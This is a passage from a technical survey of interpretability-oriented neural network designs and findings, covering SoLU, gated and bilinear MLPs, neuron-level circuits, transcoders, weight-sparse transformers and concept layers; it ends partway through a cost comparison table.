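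With SoLU and no other change, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The researchers recovered the performance by adding an extra LayerNorm immediately after the SoLU. They then trained models with 1 to 64 layers (about 10 million to 50 billion parameters), alongside GeLU baselines with the same settings. Every SoLU model performed like a baseline between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. SoLU models did somewhat better on arithmetic and somewhat worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with no overall trend across seven benchmarks. Training slowed by less than 1%.

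### The blind ratings

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated 660 of them without knowing which model each came from. They drew 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline at each of five sizes. Another 60 came from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

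In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of baseline neurons passed, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. At 64 layers, 33% of baseline neurons and 42% of SoLU neurons passed. The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the corresponding baseline and SoLU models, so part of the gain came from the normalization.

With 60 neurons per group, the 64-layer result is a difference of about five neurons. The standard error is roughly nine percentage points, about as large as the difference, so the experiment can't show that SoLU helped at this size. The gain in the smaller models is much too large to be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes, or that SoLU's effect on training changes with depth. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The raters also disagreed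 about the size of the effect. All three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons, but one passed about 20% of baseline neurons while the other two passed about 40%.

SoLU helped the team find neurons they had failed to find before, especially in the first MLP layer. Three early neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none responded to the English word. A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. In a one-layer model, a neuron that detected base64, a way of encoding data as text, raised the scores of random-looking mixed-case tokens. Neurons in such a model affect the output only through their direct contribution to the token scores, so the researchers could check this interpretation against the weights.

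### What the extra LayerNorm hides

The LayerNorm that restored performance also weakens the case for SoLU. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by a constant beforehand doesn't change the result. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature, LayerNorm can enlarge it again.

The input (1, 0, 1, 0) could represent a weak feature spread over two neurons. SoLU shrinks it to about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). The mean is 0.18 and each entry lies 0.18 from it, so LayerNorm returns (1, −1, 1, −1), leaving aside its learned scales and offsets. The much stronger input (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) after SoLU, and LayerNorm again returns (1, −1, 1, −1), so the rest of the network receives the same vector in both cases. But the raters looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where the weak pattern's nonzero entries were about a fifth as large as the strong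 pattern's largest entries. A list of the passages that activate these neurons most would leave out those that produce the weak pattern.

The division inside the softmax has no effect on the model's final output, because it scales every neuron equally and LayerNorm cancels it. Elhage and colleagues note that training with x * exp(x) instead of SoLU would give an equivalent model. The exponential remains, and it turns the 4-to-1 ratio in (4, 1, 4, 1) into about 80 to 1. It still amplifies large entries relative to small ones, but only when both occur in the same vector.

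This suggests two tiers of features. When a feature aligned with a neuron is active, it suppresses the spread-out features, and when none is active, LayerNorm restores the spread-out features to full size. For example, adding a strong feature on the second neuron to the weak pattern gives (1, 4, 1, 0). After SoLU and LayerNorm this becomes (−0.57, 1.73, −0.57, −0.60). The strong feature alone would give (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58), so the weak pattern has almost vanished. Since features are sparse, a spread-out feature would often be active when few other features are.

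The researchers found some evidence that trained models do this. One of them sorted about a thousand examples that activated a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", according to whether they fitted that description. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. He did not sort the examples blind, and he tested only one neuron, although the team had a similar impression from looking at others.

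Elhage and colleagues took these results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU penalized superposition and recovered when LayerNorm allowed it again. But they had added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may partly explain the recovery.

They also became more pessimistic about their rating method after publication. Strong activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. The team had hoped this would predict whether the neuron had one meaning in general, but later experiments made them doubt it, particularly for designs like SoLU that push large activations to be monosemantic. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore evidence about the neurons' strongest activations, and much weaker evidence about everything the layer computes.

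A commenter on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an online summary of the paper, called the result "extremely concerning for safety" because a model could look readable while its real computation stayed hidden. Nothing in the experiment suggests that training made the model hide features deliberately, but someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could still believe they had found all the features. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features than before.

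### Gated units and the meaning of a neuron

Most open models have since moved to gated units to improve performance. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces the change to Noam Shazeer, who showed in 2020 that gated variants improved transformers. It lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use the SwiGLU variant. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which uses GeLU instead of the Swish function below.

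A GeLU neuron takes one projection of the residual stream, meaning the dot product of the stream with a weight vector. A gated neuron takes two projections and multiplies them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) writes the activation of a SwiGLU neuron as

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalized stream and Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z). The neuron then adds its activation times an output vector, w_out, to the stream.

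Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and never falls below about −0.28, so the gate mostly controls how strongly the neuron responds, and the linear projection controls the sign. If the gate projection is 4 and the linear projection is 3, the activation is about 11.8. Changing the linear projection to −3 gives about −11.8, and the neuron writes in the direction opposite to w_out. If the gate projection is −4, the activation is about 0.2 in magnitude whether the linear projection is 3 or −3.

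A GeLU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so its strong activations are all positive. A gated neuron can have strong positive and strong negative activations, and the two may occur on unrelated inputs. Someone who looks only at the most positive examples misses the strong negative activations. It is also impossible to tell from the activation alone how much each projection contributed, because an activation of 12 could be 4 times 3 or 12 times 1.

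Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. Call the gate projection g and the linear projection u. When g is large, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product gu, and

gu = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

With g = 4 and u = 3, the two terms are 12.25 and 0.25, and the result is 12. With u = −3, the terms swap and the result is −12. A large positive activation therefore means that the stream points along w_in + w_gate, and a large negative one means that it points along w_gate − w_in. A researcher can calculate both directions from the weights.

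The three weight vectors also show how a neuron changes the information it reads. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* sorts neurons into six classes by whether these vectors are parallel or perpendicular to one another. A depletion neuron, for instance, detects a direction with its gate and removes that direction from the stream. A neuron's class does not show what the direction it acts on represents.

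Gating may also mildly favour representing a feature with a single neuron. Suppose a feature gives one neuron projections of 4 and 4, so that their product is 16. Spreading the feature evenly over four neurons gives each one projections of 2 and 2 and a product of 4. The combined output vector then has length 8, which is half as strong. Under SoLU the spread-out version was about a quarter as strong, and under GeLU there was almost no difference. Elhage and colleagues had listed faster-than-linear growth in a neuron's output among the properties that might reduce polysemanticity. Whether it does so in trained gated models would have to be tested.

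### Bilinear layers

Removing the Swish function from a SwiGLU layer leaves a bilinear layer, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input. Lee Sharkey proposed in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for analyzing them from their weights. While SoLU was designed to make individual neurons readable, a bilinear layer can be analyzed without using neurons as the unit of analysis.

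If a neuron's weight vectors are w and v, its activation is (w · x)(v · x), which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. The layer's output along any chosen direction adds up many such sums, so it has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a matrix that a researcher can calculate from the weights. Each entry of Q gives the strength of the interaction between two inputs. Since xᵀQx stays the same if Q is replaced by the average of Q and its transpose, Q can always be symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the output becomes

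λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This rewriting is exact for every input. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain nearly all of the output.

A neuron that multiplies its first input by its second acts like a logical AND, since it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. The symmetric matrix that represents this product has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). An input of (1, 0) activates both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel, but (1, 1) activates only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

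Pearce and colleagues found a circuit like this in a six-layer bilinear language model with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One SAE feature at the output of an MLP raised the scores of positive words such as "good" after a negation such as "not". It depended on two input features, one for the negation and one that would otherwise favour negative words, and neither had much effect alone. The matrix for this output had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Those two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

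Pearce and colleagues had their clearest success on images. An earlier interpretability challenge had asked people to find the secret rule a network used to label handwritten digits. The network answered "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found a single dominant eigenvector that showed the target picture. This one direction was enough because of squaring, which gives a large positive value for a match to either the picture or its negative. The method doesn't work on the original network, which was not bilinear.

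In image classifiers trained from different random starting points, the leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The team also built patterns from eigenvectors, without running the network, that made the classifier misclassify an image as a chosen digit when added to the image.

In deeper language models, the analysis no longer depends on weights alone. A researcher must first choose an output direction. In a shallow classifier, the final matrix supplies one for each label, but in the middle of a language model, Pearce and colleagues took their directions from SAEs trained on activations, so the results depend on the SAE. In one model, training the SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation between features and their two-eigenvector approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, while reconstruction error hardly changed. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, and the network's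 true features need not be, so an eigenvector may combine several of them.

Performance seems to drop only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared three activation functions in a six-layer model of about 30 million parameters, and the table gives the final loss for each.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU (gated with ReLU) | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
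| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data. The bilinear model made up the difference by running faster, but the researchers warn that more efficient code for the gated functions could remove this advantage. The extra data also matters more to a developer short of data than to one short of computing time.

Existing models can be converted too. Swish has a version with an adjustable parameter, z × sigmoid(βz), which becomes a straight line at β = 0. The team gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and continued training for a total of 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training but kept Swish, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took little training compared with the 3 trillion tokens originally used for TinyLlama,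 but 0.05 is several times the loss difference that Elhage and colleagues accepted with SoLU.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The belief that ordinary MLP neurons are poor units of analysis motivated both SoLU and bilinear layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges that belief with experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary SwiGLU model.

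Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons treated each coordinate of the MLP's output as a neuron, but these coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis by design. They instead used the MLP's internal activations, before the final matrix mixes them. On a subject-verb agreement test, in which the model must choose between verbs such as "is" and "are", this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

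The remaining gap came from how researchers chose the neurons. A common method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by averaging gradients as its activation moves from its value on one input to its value on another. It needs several passes through the network and can be inaccurate in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. Like attribution graphs, RelP freezes attention weights and normalization divisors, but it also freezes the sigmoid inside Swish.

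Gated units need an extra rule for assigning credit. If a unit computes 4 × 3 = 12, multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 12 to each, for a total of 24. RelP halves each factor's credit so that the total stays at 12.

With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Completeness was also almost perfect, meaning that removing those neurons destroyed nearly all of the behaviour. SAE circuits of similar size did about as well, but neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The researchers chose the circuits on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, and tested them on 40 others. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

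They then tested a two-step question, which asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph study of another model had found separate features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

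A sparse circuit shows that few neurons matter for a particular task, but those neurons need not be monosemantic and may mean other things in other contexts. In the Dallas example, one neuron in the "say Austin" group had the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston. The diagram also shows only the 23 neurons that made sense to the researchers, who left out the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

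### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders, which researchers train partly because they expect neurons to be polysemantic. The study covered 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, all with gated MLPs. For each transcoder feature, the researchers looked for a neuron with similar input and output directions. They called the feature a neuron feature if both cosine similarities exceeded a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. These matches are not accidental, since random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

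The table shows transcoders of the same width, 262,000 features, two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the transcoder's dictionary | Neuron features as a share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models, partly because these models have more neurons for the same number of transcoder features to match. Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others, so they account for most of the activity. They are rare in early layers.

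These features also seem to account for most of what a transcoder gets right about the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in each input changes each output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. Using only the neuron features also gave about 0.3, and using only the other features gave about 0.05. So even the full transcoder poorly matched the MLP's response to small changes.

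When researchers trained two transcoders from different random seeds, each with about one million features, only 22,000 features appeared in both, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In narrower transcoders, most of the recurring features were neuron features. A feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence of something real in the model.

The researchers then tested whether the original MLP could replace a transcoder if they kept only the 50 or so strongest neuron activations for each token and set the rest to zero. This worked badly at first, but much better once they trained a single linear map to correct the MLP's output. The neurons then preserved the model's next-token predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The researchers conclude that transcoders use much of their capacity on details that don't affect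 the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions and don't report giving the transcoders a similar adjustment.

Neurons did worse on narrow concepts. The team tested 1,500 two-word phrases and searched for the unit that best detected each one. The best neurons' average AUC of 0.988 was misleading, because the passage that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, it did in 75.6% of cases. Transcoders also helped explain how Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". The model used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour.

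Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on an automated test of how distinguishable a unit's activating passages are. Neurons scored about as well as the features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the full range. The same problem made Elhage and colleagues lose confidence in their own ratings. Strong activations seem to explain much of the model's behaviour but not all of it.

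The overlap between neurons and transcoder features may also be better evidence about transcoders than about neurons. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer built from neurons, so it can reduce its error by copying the most active neurons, whether or not each one represents a single concept. The overlap also depends on how the transcoder is initialized. When the researchers started a transcoder's features at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose input directions had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the final reconstruction error did not increase.

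The 2026 studies used gated models and different tests, so their results don't directly contradict the low ratings that GeLU neurons received in 2022. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may have let models represent more features without making their activations less sparse. If so, a change made for performance accidentally improved readability. Alternatively, GeLU neurons might have done equally well with better attribution methods and a separate analysis of strong activations. Training two models that differ only in whether their MLPs are gated, and tracing the same circuits in both, would help separate these explanations.

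## Sparse weights and other designs meant to be interpretable

An ordinary MLP neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream, whatever its activation function. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed almost all of these connections by training models with most of their weights at zero. This produced very small circuits, but the method takes too much compute to use on large models. Other researchers have tried constraints that require less compute but leave more of the model's computation unexplained.

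### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code that larger OpenAI models had generated. After each optimizer step, the training code keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimizer still computes a gradient for it. Training begins with a dense model and usually reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each site. A table of scores for pairs of consecutive tokens stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to memorize common pairs.

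A sparse model has few connections to spare for spreading a concept out. If one neuron writes a concept to a single residual coordinate and ten neurons read it, this takes 11 weights. Spreading the concept over eight coordinates raises the number to 88. A dense model has those weights anyway, but a sparse model has to take them from some other computation. Splitting a concept among several neurons also takes extra weights.

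The limit on nonzero weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Rotating a sparse matrix fills in its zeros, so the rotated model would exceed the limit. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of residual activations rose as they made the weights sparser.

Sparse weights differ from the sparse activations that an SAE produces. An SAE can have few active latents on each token but still have many connections between latents, including spurious ones caused by overlapping directions. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of the OpenAI team, describes sparse weights as a straightforward way to rule out those spurious connections.

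### Pruning the model to a circuit

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some Python code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single attention channel (an entry of a query, key or value vector), or a single read from or write to a residual coordinate. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

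For each node, the search learns a number that determines whether the node stays. Deleted nodes are frozen at their average activation over the training data. The training objective is the task loss plus the number of nodes kept. The team compared circuits that reached the same task loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had a similar pretraining loss. At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. Deleting only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task.

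The factor of 16 depends on what counts as a node. Counting residual coordinates makes a dense model's circuits look large, whereas the compact circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B contained only MLP neurons. Dense models may therefore be less tangled than the factor of 16 suggests, although a circuit made only of neurons leaves out the attention computation that Gao and colleagues included.

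### The quotation-mark circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The token that opens the string is either (" or ('. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read its embedding. One is positive for both tokens and so detects an opening quotation mark. The other is positive for (" and negative for (', so its sign records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to wherever the detector was active.
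3. The head copies the type to the last token, where its sign raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team thinks someone could find such a circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

A more complex circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20, so the circuit should misclassify some long nested lists as flat. The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit, then observed it in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close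 a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Correct predictions about new inputs, like these, are better evidence for an explanation than its apparent clarity.

However, the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the explanation add another 1,217 connections. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without the task examples. They chose three simple-looking circuits to interpret and spent about a day on each. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

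### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Critics have focused on the pruning. Zhang and colleagues (2026), who study vision models, point out that the case for sparsity rests mostly on circuit size, and that a small circuit can still have parts with no clear meaning. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested for a different problem, that a clear circuit can still misrepresent how the model works.

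Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly replicated the original result. Circuits were smaller than in a dense model on two tasks, but on a third, only two of the sparse models did better. He then changed a task in which the model predicts "he" or "she" after a name, so that the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

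The circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. Some nodes changed meaning after pruning.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using sentences where the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

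Normalization accounts for part of the problem. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up what remains. A few nodes can therefore produce a confident answer that they could not produce in the full model. When Drori froze the normalization divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger but didn't reliably generalize better.

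These results don't apply directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. But even with averages, the he-or-she task needed about 100 nodes. The OpenAI team also checked its three interpreted circuits by hand with activation patching, and the bracket predictions held in the unpruned model. The team concedes that its circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which deleted nodes take values from randomly chosen inputs instead of a fixed average. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training, so the 16-fold figure needs to be measured again with a better pruning method.

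### What sparse weights cost

For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, since each neuron then has fewer connections and the model has more ways to arrange them. Training on more data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made circuits larger. The team has not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

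Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of a chip's fastest units. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Another reason is that the optimizer needs gradients for the zeroed weights during training, since any of them might become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they think sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency and that frontier models of this kind are infeasible.

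To get around this, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes finding more efficient ways to train models to be interpretable, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

### Bridges to dense models

In its first attempt at extraction, the OpenAI team trains a sparse model to imitate a dense one layer by layer. Before each attention and MLP sublayer, the two models are connected by a bridge, which is a pair of small learned maps. An encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder does the reverse. A bridge therefore resembles an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual coordinates.

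Training also uses hybrid runs, because matching activations alone would not ensure that the two models compute the same things. Each hybrid run starts in one model, crosses a single bridge at some layer and finishes in the other. The objective penalizes any difference between the hybrid's predictions and those of the dense model.

The team tested the method on a dense model with four layers. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and found the sparse model's coordinate for the type of mark. They then calculated how that coordinate would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they edited a coordinate for whether a line of code should end in a colon. The effect was in the right direction but weaker.

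The edits show that each coordinate corresponds to a direction that influences the dense model. The edits don't show that the dense model computes that direction with the same circuit, and a simple linear probe might have found a usable direction too. The researchers also chose both coordinates by hand. They suggest that a bridged model trained only on examples of deception or refusal could be affordable for a frontier model, but they didn't test this in the paper.

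### Explaining individual weights

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for explanations that hold over a model's whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that identifies such text.

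To test a program, they restored the weight only at the positions where the program predicted it mattered. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If restoring the weight at the predicted positions lowers the loss to 2.002, the program accounts for 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight at all the other positions instead. If this lowers the loss to 2.009, those positions account for 10%. A weight passed if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. The program also had to select no more than half of all positions, since a program that selected every position would account for the whole effect.

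The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero MLP weights passed on new text. The stricter test required reliably high scores over ten separate samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

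Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they provide the fairest comparison. The gap arises partly because removing one weight from a dense model usually has almost no effect, which leaves little to explain and makes the score noisy. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the stricter test. This kind of explanation also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation.

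### A testbed with sparse activations

Another way to force specialization is to limit how many neurons can be active. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and on every token it keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Rescaling can't restore the zeroed activations, whereas it could restore the ones that SoLU made small.

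The researchers scored 100 neurons on automated descriptions, where guessing would give 0.5. The sparse neurons scored 0.866. A dense model with the same validation loss scored 0.605, and a dense model with equally wide MLPs scored 0.667, so width alone doesn't explain the gain. For 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for its predicted word, and the median was 12 neurons. These circuits may be less complete than they look, because the researchers removed only MLP neurons and left attention intact. They also set the removed neurons to zero, as Drori did.

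The model is more useful for checking other tools, because its MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of total and active features. They then matched each true output vector to the most similar learned vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE reproduced the layer's output well, with a normalized reconstruction error of 3.8%, even though its learned directions were mostly wrong. Real models are unlikely to be easier, since nobody knows how many features to look for.

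### Concept layers

The designs so far make a network's parts easier to label, but people or programs still have to label them after training. A concept bottleneck builds the labels into the network, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from them.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such designs, requires the labelled parts to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A strict bottleneck goes further by making the output depend only on the labelled concepts. It often performs worse, since no list of concepts covers everything a task needs. Hybrid designs add an unlabelled side channel, which recovers performance but lets information bypass the labels. Some train the side channel to carry as little information about the concepts as possible.

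The largest example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, meaning it learns to fill in masked tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built an automatic labelling system with over 33,000 concepts and applied it to more than a trillion tokens of text. They then placed a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the matrix that produces token scores.

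The concept layer is additive, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions. For example, a score of 4.0 might consist of 1.7 from one concept, 0.8 from another and 1.5 from a residual part that belongs to no concept. Deleting or strengthening a concept changes the score by a known amount, so the concepts are part of how the model computes its prediction. But information can also reach the output through the residual part, bypassing the concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that the share of the prediction passing through concepts grows with training compute, though some still passes through the residual part.

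A more serious limitation is that the concept layer, which holds 4% of the parameters, comes after a large transformer whose internal vectors are not constrained in this way. A researcher could see that the concept "medical advice" raised a word's score, but not how the earlier layers activated that concept. If those layers computed a plan that matched none of the 33,000 concepts, its influence could appear as a mixture of harmless concepts.

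To measure how much concept layers reduce performance, the team trained models with and without them over a thousandfold range of compute, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. They describe the reduction as small and constant across scales. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Those models also differ from it in data and training method, so the 10% gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer.

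### Separate streams

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides the residual stream into two vectors of equal width. The token stream starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs add to it. The design also limits how attention heads mix information. In the strictest version, each head works on its own slice of the vector. In the version Kerce and Fox recommend, heads can exchange whole slices, scaled by one number for each pair of heads, and a researcher can read those numbers from a small table.

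The stream labels correctly identify which kind of sublayer wrote each part. But an ordinary residual stream is already a sum of sublayer outputs, so researchers can separate the attention and MLP contributions in any transformer by recording those outputs. The new restriction is that attention takes its values only from the token stream, so it can't directly copy anything an MLP computes at one position to another.

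Information can still cross between the streams. Attention computes its queries and keys from the sum of both, so the MLPs influence which tokens each head attends to and therefore what enters the token stream. The MLPs also take this sum as input. Removing the token stream after training raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%, so both contribute to the model's predictions, but these figures don't measure what either stream represents.

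The constraints did visibly affect the attention heads. When the heads were independent, the best one found the correct antecedent of a pronoun or description 48.3% of the time, compared with 25 to 30% for heads in the dense version. Kerce and Fox also sharpened the attention patterns by up to 16 times. The models still worked, which they took as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms. But sharpening raised the loss by 20% in the version with unrestricted mixing, compared with 16% and 27% in the constrained versions, so this robustness can't be credited to the constraints.

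The recommended mixing raised validation loss by 2.5%, from 2.42 to 2.48, and fully independent mixing raised it by about 8%, to 2.62. The baseline for both already had two streams. In a separate comparison with a different vocabulary and less training, two streams had a loss of 2.67, about 3% higher than the 2.58 for one stream. The recommended mixing therefore probably raises loss by more than 2.5% relative to an ordinary transformer. The 2.5% increase in loss (0.06) lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%, and the 8% increase (0.20) lowers it by about 18%.

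### Comparing the costs

| Design | Model size | Measured cost | What was held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Approximate capability |
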